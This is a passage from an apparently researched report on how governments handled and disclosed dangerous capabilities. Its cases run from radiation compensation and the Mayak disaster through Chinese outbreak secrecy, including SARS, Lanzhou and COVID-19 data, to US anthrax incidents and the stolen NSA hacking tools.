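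The act originally paid $50,000 to downwinders, $75,000 to test participants and $100,000 to uranium miners. Claimants had to show that they had been in a listed place or job and later developed a listed disease. They did not have to prove that radiation had caused it, which nobody can do for an individual cancer. This makes the scheme practical, but the number of payments is therefore not the number of people the weapons programme made ill.

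The original act covered people in parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona but left out many others, including the New Mexico families who had lived near the first atomic test in July 1945. Supporters had been trying for years to add them when the programme expired and closed to new claims on 10 June 2024.

Congress revived and expanded the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in July 2025, as part of a tax and spending law. Downwinders and test participants now receive $100,000, and the act covers downwinders throughout New Mexico, Utah and Idaho. The employment cutoff for uranium workers moved from 1971 to 1990. A new category pays at least $50,000 to people with certain cancers who lived near nuclear waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Downwinders who had already received $50,000 get no more, according to New Mexico Political Report's *Downwinders have a new way to apply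 for compensation* (2026). Other claimants must apply by the end of 2027.

The scheme created by the 2025 law began slowly. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 12/31/2025* (2025) lists 7,085 claims under that law and 1,008 approvals, worth $76.1 million. EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026) reports more than 67,000 claims and 14,000 approvals by 17 November 2026. The Justice Department (2026) put the awards to newly eligible people at more than $1 billion. By late August 2026, awards since 1990 had reached almost $3.4 billion for about 52,000 approved claims, and another 41,000 claims were pending.

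The expansion leaves out people who lived downwind of Hanford. Thousands of them sued the companies that had run the plant, and the last of the cases were settled in 2015. Marshall Islanders do not qualify as downwinders either. The United States gave their government a $150 million fund in 1986, but a tribunal later awarded them more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

Workers who became ill at Hanford can claim compensation under state law, but the Department of Energy contests many of the claims. IBTimes UK's *US Spent Nearly $12M Fighting Compensation Claims From Workers Sickened* reports that 102 workers filed new claims between 2023 and mid-2026. Washington state approved three-quarters of them, and the department appealed all but seven of the approvals. Workers have won almost nine in ten of the department's past appeals.

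### The Soviet plutonium complex at Mayak

The Soviet Union harmed its own citizens on a larger scale at Mayak, its first plutonium plant, in the southern Urals. From 1949 to 1956 the plant poured about three million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. Officials later moved about 7,500 people away without telling them why, and researchers have since found higher rates of leukaemia and other cancers among those who lived along the river. On 29 September 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling failed, spreading radioactive material over an area where about 270,000 people lived. A local newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had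 received reports of the accident by the early 1960s but had not published them. Moscow admitted the explosion in 1989, after 32 years, slightly less time than the American government had taken to disclose the Green Run. The main difference was that Hanford's neighbours could demand the plant's records and sue its operators, whereas the Techa villagers had to wait for their government to release the information.

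## Chinese handling of laboratory accidents and outbreak data

The best-documented Chinese cases involve civilian laboratories, vaccine plants and health agencies, not weapons programmes. They are still relevant to how a state guards and reports dangerous capabilities, because the Chinese government controls the laboratories, the hospitals that treat the first patients and the newspapers that might report an accident. Local officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they have much the same reason to stay silent about an accident at a vaccine plant as Soviet officials had after the leak at Sverdlovsk.

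### The SARS epidemic of 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia that spreads from person to person, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. It reached 29 countries and killed 774 of the more than 8,000 people who caught it, according to *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS, Guangdong Province*.

Secrecy slowed the response from the start. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang wrote in 2004 that a "top secret" expert report on the disease reached Guangdong's health bureau in January and went unread for almost three days because nobody authorized to open it was available. China gave the World Health Organization (WHO) its first figures in February, three months after the first cases.

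*Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004) dates the start of Beijing's SARS outbreak to 5 March 2003. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that the city had 12 cases and was safe to visit. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a Beijing military hospital, had heard from colleagues that one army hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients. He wrote to two television stations, which did not use his letter. Time magazine published his account on 8 April.

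Military hospitals did not report their patients to the city's health authorities, so some civilian officials may not have known the true total. But according to Time, hospitals moved SARS patients into ambulances and a hotel to hide them from WHO inspectors, so whoever ordered this was taking part in a cover-up.

On 20 April, more than six weeks after the outbreak began, the government raised Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339. It also dismissed Zhang and the city's mayor. By the end of the month, hospitals were admitting more than 100 SARS patients a day. The city eventually recorded 2,521 probable cases, about 16% of them among health workers. Some of these workers could have protected themselves if they had known in March that the disease was in their wards.

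In 2004 the government introduced an online system that let hospitals report dangerous infections to the national disease agency without going through local officials. Jiang became a popular hero for a time, but the authorities detained him for several weeks in 2004 after he urged party leaders to admit that the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 was wrong.

### SARS infections at a Beijing institute, 2004

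The next SARS outbreak in Beijing began inside the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). Scientists at its virology institute moved SARS virus from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one, believing they had killed it, but they had not checked that their method worked.

In March 2004, a graduate student who had worked at the institute went into hospital with pneumonia and infected a nurse. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the disease then passed through three generations of cases among relatives and health workers and killed one person, the student's mother. The health ministry announced the nurse's illness on 22 April, about four weeks after the student fell ill. It first counted nine cases, but investigators later found two more from February, so the institute had missed an earlier warning.

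After the epidemic ended in July 2003, laboratories confirmed 17 further SARS infections worldwide. Thirteen came from laboratory accidents, which infected six laboratory workers and, through them or their contacts, seven other people. Four of the workers were at the Beijing institute, and adding the seven others gives the total of eleven cases there. The other two workers were in Singapore and Taiwan.

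The Taiwanese case happened at a military research institute. In December 2003 a lieutenant colonel found a leaking waste bag and cleaned it up badly because he was in a hurry to travel. He then flew to a conference in Singapore. WHO investigators found that the institute's staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting accidents.

In July 2004 the Chinese health ministry blamed the outbreak on negligence at the institute. Li Liming, the head of China CDC, resigned, and the ministry punished other officials. That November the government issued national rules on laboratory safety. Officials disclosed this outbreak faster than the one in 2003, isolated hundreds of contacts, and stopped it within weeks. It was also easier to admit, because the first recognized patients were in ordinary hospitals and other countries were watching for SARS.

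### The Lanzhou brucellosis leak of 2019

In July and August 2019 a state-owned plant in the north-western city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant while making animal vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock. Bacteria survived in the plant's waste gas and drifted downwind to a veterinary research institute. In people, brucellosis causes fever and joint pain that can last for years, though it seldom kills and rarely spreads from person to person.

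The leak was discovered by chance on 28 November, when two students at the institute tested positive. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* reports that 181 of the 671 staff and students whose blood was tested by 25 December had antibodies to the bacterium. Thirteen people from a province in the far north-east, who had worked at the institute in August, also tested positive, which helped date the leak.

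City officials named the plant and the cause on 26 December, four months after the leak ended and four weeks after the first positive tests. They took much longer to disclose the scale of the outbreak. In September 2020 they announced that 3,245 people had tested positive, and by 30 November the number had risen to 10,528. These people had been exposed to the bacterium, but not all became ill, and only one of the first 181 had symptoms when doctors tested them.

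It is unclear when the plant's managers learned that the disinfectant had expired. The authorities withdrew the plant's licence to make the vaccine, and the company apologized and punished eight employees. By late 2020, 3,244 people had signed compensation agreements, fewer than a third of those who had tested positive. Officials have not published details of the patients' health or said which of the plant's two vaccine strains escaped.

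A similar accident had already happened in Gerona, Spain, where a ventilation failure at a vaccine plant infected 28 of 164 workers but none of the neighbours, according to *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* In December 2020 another Chinese company, in Chongqing, had an outbreak among its staff. *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* reports that the company tested all 140 employees and stopped production, and that the bacteria did not spread outside. The investigators attributed the outbreak to workers handling live vaccine in the open without protective covers.

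### Early warnings about COVID-19

COVID-19 is a harder case because nobody has established that a laboratory accident took place. Chinese officials' handling of information about the outbreak is much better documented than its origin.

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The government had built a disease-reporting system after SARS, but The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases out of it. On 30 December Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat that patients had a disease like SARS. The city announced the outbreak the next day. On 3 January police made Li sign a statement saying he had spread false information.

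Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. Investigators from Beijing later found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew their reprimand and apologized to his family.

National officials also held back what they knew. The Associated Press reported in April 2020 that the head of the national health commission had privately told provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The government did not tell the public until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

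### The genome, the deleted sequences and the market samples

A virus's genome lets scientists elsewhere design tests and vaccines. The Associated Press found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the full genome by 2 January and that two other government laboratories did so within days. The health commission had forbidden laboratories to publish without permission. On 11 January a Shanghai team under Zhang Yongzhen released its sequence anyway through an Australian colleague. The next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

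The nine-day delay was short compared with the months it took to publish the SARS genome in 2003. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) says the first genome came out quickly and let scientists develop tests. But Chinese laboratories had the sequence while cases were doubling about once a week.

In March 2020, researchers at Wuhan University put partial virus sequences from early patients into a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In June they asked the NIH to withdraw the sequences, and it did, as its rules allow. Jesse Bloom, an American biologist, recovered 13 of them from cloud storage in 2021. He thought someone had probably removed them to obscure their existence. A Chinese vice minister said that a journal had cut a line from the team's paper about where to find the data, so the researchers had seen no need to keep it in the database.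 The paper did list the main mutations, which weakens the case for a cover-up. The recovered sequences did not settle where the virus came from.

The longest documented delay concerns the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Between January and March 2020, Chinese teams took 923 swabs from stalls, drains and equipment there, and 73 contained the virus. They also tested 457 animals in and around the market and found no infections. The animals included rats, stray cats and frozen rabbits, but apparently no raccoon dogs or civets. Both species can catch the virus, and traders had sold them there in earlier years.

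Swabs from the market also picked up genetic material from animals that had been nearby. China CDC did not share those data until 2023, three years after it took the samples, when foreign researchers noticed them in an international database. The files soon became unavailable again, but the researchers had already found raccoon dog DNA in swabs that also contained the virus. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* calls this further evidence that susceptible animals had been at the market, though not proof that they were infected.

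### What WHO asked for and did not receive

In 2021 WHO set up an advisory group of 27 scientists, known as SAGO, to study where the virus came from. When the group published its report in June 2025, WHO (2025) said that China had still not shared three kinds of information:

- Early sequences: the group wanted 508 viral sequences from patients in January and February 2020, which Chinese researchers had uploaded to a national database but not made public.
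- Animals: it wanted to know which species traders had sold at Wuhan's markets, in what numbers and from which farms, and the results of any tests on those farms.
- Laboratories: it asked for staff health records, safety audits and interviews at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre. China refused.

An international team that visited the institute in 2021 made no physical inspection and received only spoken assurances that staff followed the safety rules.

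Chinese authorities had investigated animals much more thoroughly after SARS. In early 2004 they tested 18 animals at a market in Guangdong before killing them and found the virus in 14. They then visited farms across 12 provinces that had supplied the market and tested more than a thousand animals. WHO has received no comparable data for the farms that supplied Wuhan.

The American and German governments also did not give WHO the evidence behind their intelligence reports when it asked. Germany replied that its report was not finished.

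### Beijing's account

The Chinese government says it has been open throughout. In an April 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office said that China had informed WHO promptly, released the virus's genome and shared its findings on the virus's origin. It proposed moving the search for the origin to other countries, especially the United States.

China did admit international teams in 2020 and 2021, and its scientists gave presentations to the advisory group. They also tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan donors, as the 2021 team had recommended, and found no sign of infection before December 2019. Searching foreign laboratories might also be reasonable, but it would not explain why China has withheld the records from Wuhan.

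### The dispute over the pandemic's origin

The two main explanations for the origin of COVID-19 are that the virus passed to people from an animal, perhaps at the Huanan market, and that someone caught it through research, either in a laboratory or while collecting samples. A research accident could have involved a natural virus rather than an engineered one.

The main evidence for an animal origin is that early cases clustered around the market. About a third of the 174 known patients who fell ill in December 2019 had a link to the market, and even those without one tended to live nearby. The virus also had two early lineages, and one analysis concluded that it had probably jumped to people more than once, which would be more likely if infected animals were on sale. But doctors may have found more cases near the market because they looked harder there. Nobody has found an infected animal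 from before the outbreak, and infected people could have brought the virus to the market.

Supporters of the research-accident theory point out that the outbreak began in a city with a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells. None of its closest known relatives has one. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American partners had sought US money to put such sites into bat coronaviruses. The Pentagon's research agency rejected the proposal, and there is no public evidence that anyone did the work. More distant coronaviruses have similar sites, so this one could have arisen naturally.

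The institute had held a related virus since 2013, but its genome is only 96.1% identical to that of the pandemic virus. A virus from a bat in Laos is closer, at 96.8%, but still differs at roughly 950 of about 30,000 positions. Both are too different to have been the direct source. According to Al Jazeera, a US intelligence report declassified in 2023 said that some of the institute's researchers had probably not taken adequate precautions at times. It found no direct evidence that the institute had the pandemic virus or a close enough ancestor, or that a specific accident had started the pandemic.

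Official bodies have weighed this evidence differently:

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's advisory group, June 2025 | Animal | "Best supported" but inconclusive |
| CIA, January 2025 | Research accident | Low |
| US Department of Energy | Research accident | Low |
| FBI | Research accident | Moderate |
| Four other US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Animal | Low in 2021; current level not public |

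The American positions come from a January 2025 memo described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The memo describes both explanations as plausible and says that two agencies, whose names are redacted, changed their confidence levels because of new reporting. Justin Hart gives the confidence levels of the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory explanation. Klepper (2025) reports in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* that the CIA's change of view was not based on new intelligence. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%, but the service has not published its evidence.

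The Trump administration has gone further than its intelligence agencies. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. In June 2026 ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, made the same claim in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* without giving a level of confidence. It released documents that it said showed Anthony Fauci, a former senior US health official, influencing the agencies' assessments. Fauci has denied misleading Congress or covering up the virus's origin. According to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026), nobody had independently verified the documents.

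Members of WHO's advisory group also disagreed. Those from China, Russia and Cambodia asked the group to leave their names off the report, and another member resigned. A Cuban member signed but objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. The group's chair called the intelligence reports "very speculative", according to Health Policy Watch. The group preferred published science, which is easier to check but can cover only what researchers have been able to study. Because China has shared so little about its laboratories, the lack of published evidence for an accident there is weak evidence against one.

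### Why the withheld data matter either way

The evidence that China withheld data does not depend on where the virus came from. Police reprimanded Li, the health commission restricted publication, and China CDC held back the market data. WHO asked for the 508 sequences and did not receive them.

China's secrecy does not show how the outbreak began. It has withheld both laboratory records, which might expose an accident, and records of the animal trade, which might expose illegal wildlife sales and officials who tolerated them. It may also have refused inspections because it objects to foreigners investigating its institutions, as many governments would.

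Hart quotes a US intelligence memo from October 2023 as saying that proof that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would be "a significant factor supporting laboratory origin". Tests from the farms that supplied the market could strengthen the case that the virus spread from animals. Much of this evidence, if it still exists, is in China. Samples and memories do not last, so a long delay in providing access can have the same effect as a permanent refusal.

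### The influenza strain of 1977

An older Chinese outbreak may also have begun with research. In May 1977, H1N1 influenza, a strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier, broke out in northern China. The Soviet Union reported it that November, and it soon spread around the world. It mostly affected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to the strain before. Its genes were nearly identical to those of viruses from around 1950. A virus circulating unnoticed since then would have collected many mutations, so this one had almost certainly been kept in a freezer.

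It is uncertain how the H1N1 strain got out. It could have escaped in a laboratory accident, or researchers could have given people a live or insufficiently weakened virus in a vaccine trial. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, thought a vaccine trial more likely than a laboratory accident. They noted that outbreaks began in several places at about the same time and that countries were then preparing vaccines against a feared return of H1N1. They considered a biological weapon unlikely. The American virologist Peter Palese wrote that a Chinese colleague had told him of vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits. Chinese and Soviet laboratories denied having worked with the strain, and no government has accepted responsibility.

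### The Biosecurity Law and reporting since 2021

China's Biosecurity Law, passed in October 2020, took effect on 15 April 2021. It requires government approval for laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels. Hospitals and laboratories must promptly report infectious diseases and unexplained clusters of illness. The law forbids anyone, including local officials, to conceal or delay these reports or to stop others from making them.

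The law also gives the state tight control over what becomes public. Government departments release information about major biosecurity events, and the law bans spreading false information, which is what police had accused Li of doing. Researchers must notify the authorities before they give foreigners data on Chinese people's genetic material. A doctor who reports an unusual pneumonia to her superiors has more protection than Li had, but she still takes a risk if she tells colleagues or the public. A revised infectious-disease law, in force since September 2025, shields people from liability if an outbreak they report turns out to be a false alarm.

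The evidence that China's reporting has improved is mixed. When China dropped its COVID-19 restrictions in December 2022, it recorded only a handful of deaths for weeks while hospitals filled, and its health commission stopped publishing daily case counts. In mid-January 2023, officials announced nearly 60,000 hospital deaths over about five weeks. Outside researchers have estimated that the wave killed more than a million people.

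Officials responded faster in November 2023, when WHO asked about a surge of pneumonia in children. Within a day, they provided data that pointed to familiar germs. This is encouraging, but officials had little to hide in an ordinary winter outbreak.

Chinese scientists have also been open about some laboratory work. In 2025 scientists at the Wuhan institute published a study of a newly found bat coronavirus that can infect human cells, and said they had grown it at biosafety level 2 with some added precautions. Many foreign scientists would want level 3. Because of this disclosure, WHO's advisory group could discuss whether the precautions were safe enough, and it advised countries to consider stricter rules for such viruses. The group still has no comparable records from the institute for 2019.

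## Anthrax from US government laboratories

American government laboratories have also lost control of dangerous germs. In the deadliest case, which was deliberate, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in autumn 2001. Almost seven years later, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence institute. In 2014 and 2015, other federal laboratories turned out to have forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom and to have shipped live anthrax they believed was dead.

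### The letters of 2001

The sender mailed the letters from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, in two batches postmarked 18 September and 9 October 2001. Investigators recovered four letters, addressed to NBC News, the New York Post and Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another probably went to a publishing company in Florida, where a photo editor became the first person to die. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution.

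Two of the dead worked at the Brentwood postal centre in Washington. Senate staff opened the letter to Daschle on 15 October, but Brentwood stayed open until 21 October, the day the first of the two men died. Health officials had not expected spores to leak from a sealed envelope. This was an honest mistake, unlike the Soviet lies about Sverdlovsk, but in both cities people at high risk went without antibiotics for days.

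### Hatfill, Ivins and the flask

Tests soon identified the spores as the Ames strain, which scientists have found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. Investigators knew of 15 American and three foreign laboratories that held it, so they looked for someone with access to one of them.

For years the best-known suspect was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army institute, USAMRIID, from 1997 to 1999. Eight people gave his name to the FBI in the first four months. Two days before each mailing he had obtained an antibiotic used against anthrax, and his training slides described an attack by letter. Both had innocent explanations, since he had a persistent sinus infection and people in his field often prepared such scenarios. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called him a "person of interest". Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement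 worth about $5.8 million. It then cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms holding the batch of spores that the FBI had by then identified as the source.

The FBI identified that batch by genetic testing. When scientists grew spores from the letters, a few colonies looked different from the rest because they carried mutations. The scientists developed tests for four of these mutations and applied them to about a thousand samples of the Ames strain from various laboratories. Eight samples had all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to a flask of spores at USAMRIID that Ivins had prepared in 1997 and looked after.

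The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. The anthrax vaccine programme he had devoted his career to was failing, and the attacks revived it. The mailbox stood outside an office of a sorority he had been obsessed with for decades. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

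Investigators found little physical evidence. Fibres on the envelopes matched nothing from their searches, and none of the photocopiers they checked had produced the notes. The FBI asked a National Research Council committee to review its methods, and in 2011 the committee questioned the genetic evidence too. The spores in the letters were consistent with those in the flask, but the same mutations could have arisen separately in another culture. The committee found that it was "not possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about the spores' origin from the scientific evidence alone, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the* (2011).

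This finding does not clear Ivins, because prosecutors never relied on the science alone. He remains the most likely sender. Even if someone else mailed the letters, the strain almost certainly came from a laboratory, so one of its custodians failed to keep it secure.

### What the screening missed

In 2009 a federal judge authorized a panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's medical records. The records went back to 1978, two years before he was hired at Fort Detrick, the Maryland base that houses USAMRIID, according to CBS News. Lawfare reports that the panel found his history of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous germs. Ivins had put question marks beside items about his psychiatric history, including hallucinations and improbable beliefs, and the Army did not follow up, according to the International Business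 Times' *US army could have prevented 2001 'anthrax mail attacks'*.

The panel said the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). That is easier to say in hindsight, and the panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the case. Most people with a psychiatric history never harm anyone, and a strict rule on psychiatric history might lead scientists to avoid treatment or hide it. But the Army could have asked about the question marks without adopting such a rule.

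The panel made 14 recommendations. One was that anyone who wants a security clearance should have to agree to release medical records, according to The Washington Times (2011).

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, relies partly on an FBI records check. In 2024 this check barred 18 people, most because of their immigration status or a criminal conviction. Ivins, who had no conviction, would probably have passed it. Since 2012, employers have also had to assess the suitability of staff who work with the highest-risk agents, including anthrax, and to keep monitoring them.

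### Anthrax in Atlanta and smallpox in Bethesda

On 5 June 2014 a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared samples of anthrax and seven other dangerous agents, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*. Staff in laboratories with less protection then worked with the samples, believing the bacteria were dead. Eight days later a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate that should have stayed clear.

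CDC announced the incident on 19 June and said that about 75 employees might have been exposed. It later advised 29 who might have breathed in spores to keep taking antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach*. The Medical Laboratory Observer's *CDC releases report on anthrax incident, highlights steps to improve laboratory quality* (2014) reports that nobody fell ill and that CDC concluded exposure had been "extremely unlikely".

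That summer CDC's leaders also learned of an older mistake. One of the agency's influenza laboratories had sent a poultry laboratory a sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu virus. Staff had known since May, but the director did not hear until July. He closed both CDC laboratories temporarily and halted shipments from the agency's high-containment laboratories.

On 1 July 2014, scientists clearing a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labelled as smallpox. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and by international agreement only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, may keep the virus. The vials probably dated from the 1950s. CDC found live virus in two of them, but they were sealed and there was no sign that anyone had been exposed.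 The government announced the discovery within about a week. No inventory had listed the vials for decades, so nobody would have noticed if they had been stolen.

### The shipments from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army base in the Utah desert, supplied dead anthrax spores to laboratories that were developing tests and treatments. On 22 May 2015 a company told CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment. The company was a commercial laboratory in Maryland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

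The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) describes how staff irradiated each batch of anthrax to kill the spores, checked part of it for growth and issued a "death certificate" if nothing grew. They certified 86 batches between 2004 and 2015. When staff used a new method to retest the 33 batches still in stock, they found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO counted 575 live shipments, which commercial couriers had carried. Thirty-one workers took antibiotics, but nobody fell ill.

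The check could easily miss a few live spores. If 20 remain in a well-mixed batch and a technician tests 5% of it, each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part. The technician will therefore miss all 20 about 36% of the time. To be certain that none remained, the technician would have to test the whole batch, leaving none to ship.

Researchers also knew little about how much radiation different batches needed, or whether damaged spores could repair themselves. The Army could not say whether the new method would have found live spores at the time of the original tests.

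Better management might still have caught the problem. Dugway's leaders played down earlier accidents in reports to their superiors, and investigators found evidence that staff had manipulated some of the documents used to certify that the spores were dead. Outside inspectors came only every two or three years and did not review production methods. Laboratories tended to cut back their work before announced visits.

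In July 2015 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work called the episode "a massive institutional failure", but the first Pentagon review held nobody accountable, according to Stars and Stripes' *DOD* (2015). The Army's December report concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments, but it named twelve people, including two former Dugway commanders, and recommended that the Army consider holding them accountable. One of the commanders had "repeatedly deflected blame", according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

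That conclusion is defensible because investigators could not show that better conduct would have prevented the shipments. But it is a less convincing reason to excuse the managers, who were responsible for investigating warnings whatever the state of the science.

### How often accidents happen

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program oversaw 230 institutions and 8,902 people with approved access. It received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of thefts. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth, the institution recovered the missing material. A "release" can be as small as a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and none of the releases caused illness. The figures for 2019 were similar, with 13 losses and 219 releases, according to Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*.

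Only 83 of the 273 releases came from registered institutions, or roughly one release a year for every three institutions. Most of the others probably happened in hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff can handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. The published figures do not separate releases at federal laboratories from those at universities and companies, so it is not possible to tell from them whether federal laboratories are safer.

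The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness among the public, from regulated work since 2003. But workers have fallen ill, and Richard Henkel and colleagues at CDC counted 11 infections in 727 reports of thefts, losses and releases from 2004 to 2010. In 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died after catching a weakened strain of plague in his laboratory. The rules exempted that strain, so his death does not contradict the programme's record.

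Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports worldwide for a 2023 review in *The Lancet Microbe*. They found 309 laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of germs from laboratories. About half of the infections were from a single type of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, so most of the total is weak evidence about high-containment work. The counts also can't be turned into an accident rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with these germs or how many accidents went unpublished.

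Like the official list of Broken Arrows, these counts leave out failures that nobody has noticed or reported. Dugway's shipments went uncounted for about a decade, and a count of thefts could easily miss one by someone with Ivins's access, because he was authorized to use his flask. In 2016 GAO found 21 cases since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill dangerous germs completely. The Select Agent Program had initially identified only ten.

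### Oversight since Dugway

GAO reported in 2017 that the Select Agent Program was not fully independent, because the two agencies that run it, CDC and the Department of Agriculture, also have laboratories that it regulates. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Pentagon had made progress on the Army's 35 recommendations but had no way to measure whether the changes were working.

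The Federal Select Agent Program can still stop work at a powerful institution. In 2019 CDC suspended USAMRIID's research on the most dangerous germs, partly because of problems with its system for decontaminating waste water. Inspectors now usually report quickly too, and in 2025 they sent 88% of their reports within 30 working days despite a 43-day lapse in government funding (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

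In April 2025 the health department shut down research at another Fort Detrick laboratory, the NIH's Integrated Research Facility, which studied Ebola and other deadly viruses at the highest level of containment. Officials blamed misconduct by contract staff that had damaged the safety culture. Press reports said one worker had allegedly made a hole in a colleague's protective equipment. If true, this was deliberate harm by an insider with approved access.

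The following month President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a germ more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The order also ended funding for such work in China and other countries whose oversight the government considers inadequate. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. Some scientists objected that the definition was so vague that it could cover ordinary research on diseases such as tuberculosis.

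The order gave officials 120 days to replace the existing policy on high-risk pathogen research, and they missed that deadline in September 2025. Because a funding rule has little effect on companies that take no federal money, the order also called for a separate plan to cover privately funded research, including any new laws needed.

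## Hacking tools stolen from the NSA and the CIA

In 2016 and 2017, outsiders published two sets of secret hacking tools, one built by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the other by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The tools were not weapons of mass destruction, but they were dangerous capabilities in a state's custody, and they existed only as files.

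A thief steals a file by copying it. The owner still has the original, so an inventory that could reveal a missing warhead would not reveal the theft. The owner also cannot undo the theft by recovering the stolen copy, because the thief can make any number of others. The same would be true of stolen model weights. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the NSA's loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, but unlike a missile, a stolen hacking tool can be used more than once.

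Many hacking tools exploit a flaw that a program's maker does not know about. The maker can remedy the theft of such a tool by repairing the flaw. The tool then stops working on every computer whose owner installs the repair.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction NSA hacking tools and published some of them as a sample. The tools worked against network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. The group kept publishing for months, and its most damaging release, on 14 April 2017, contained tools for breaking into Windows computers. One of these, EternalBlue, could take over a computer across a network without its user doing anything.

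Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, although some officials had wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft.

The government has not said publicly how the tools got out. In September 2016, investigators were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer and that Russian hackers had found them there. Four people with knowledge of the inquiry described the theory to Reuters, and Fortune (2016) carried the report.

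Another possible source was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested two weeks after the group first appeared. *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up* (Abdollah and Tucker, 2019) reports that agents found 50 terabytes of material in his car, his home and an unlocked shed. Investigators said his Twitter account had sent messages hours before the tools appeared online, including one that read "shelf life, three weeks". But the Shadow Brokers kept publishing while Martin was in custody, and prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to anyone. He pleaded guilty to keeping secret documents and received nine years in prison.

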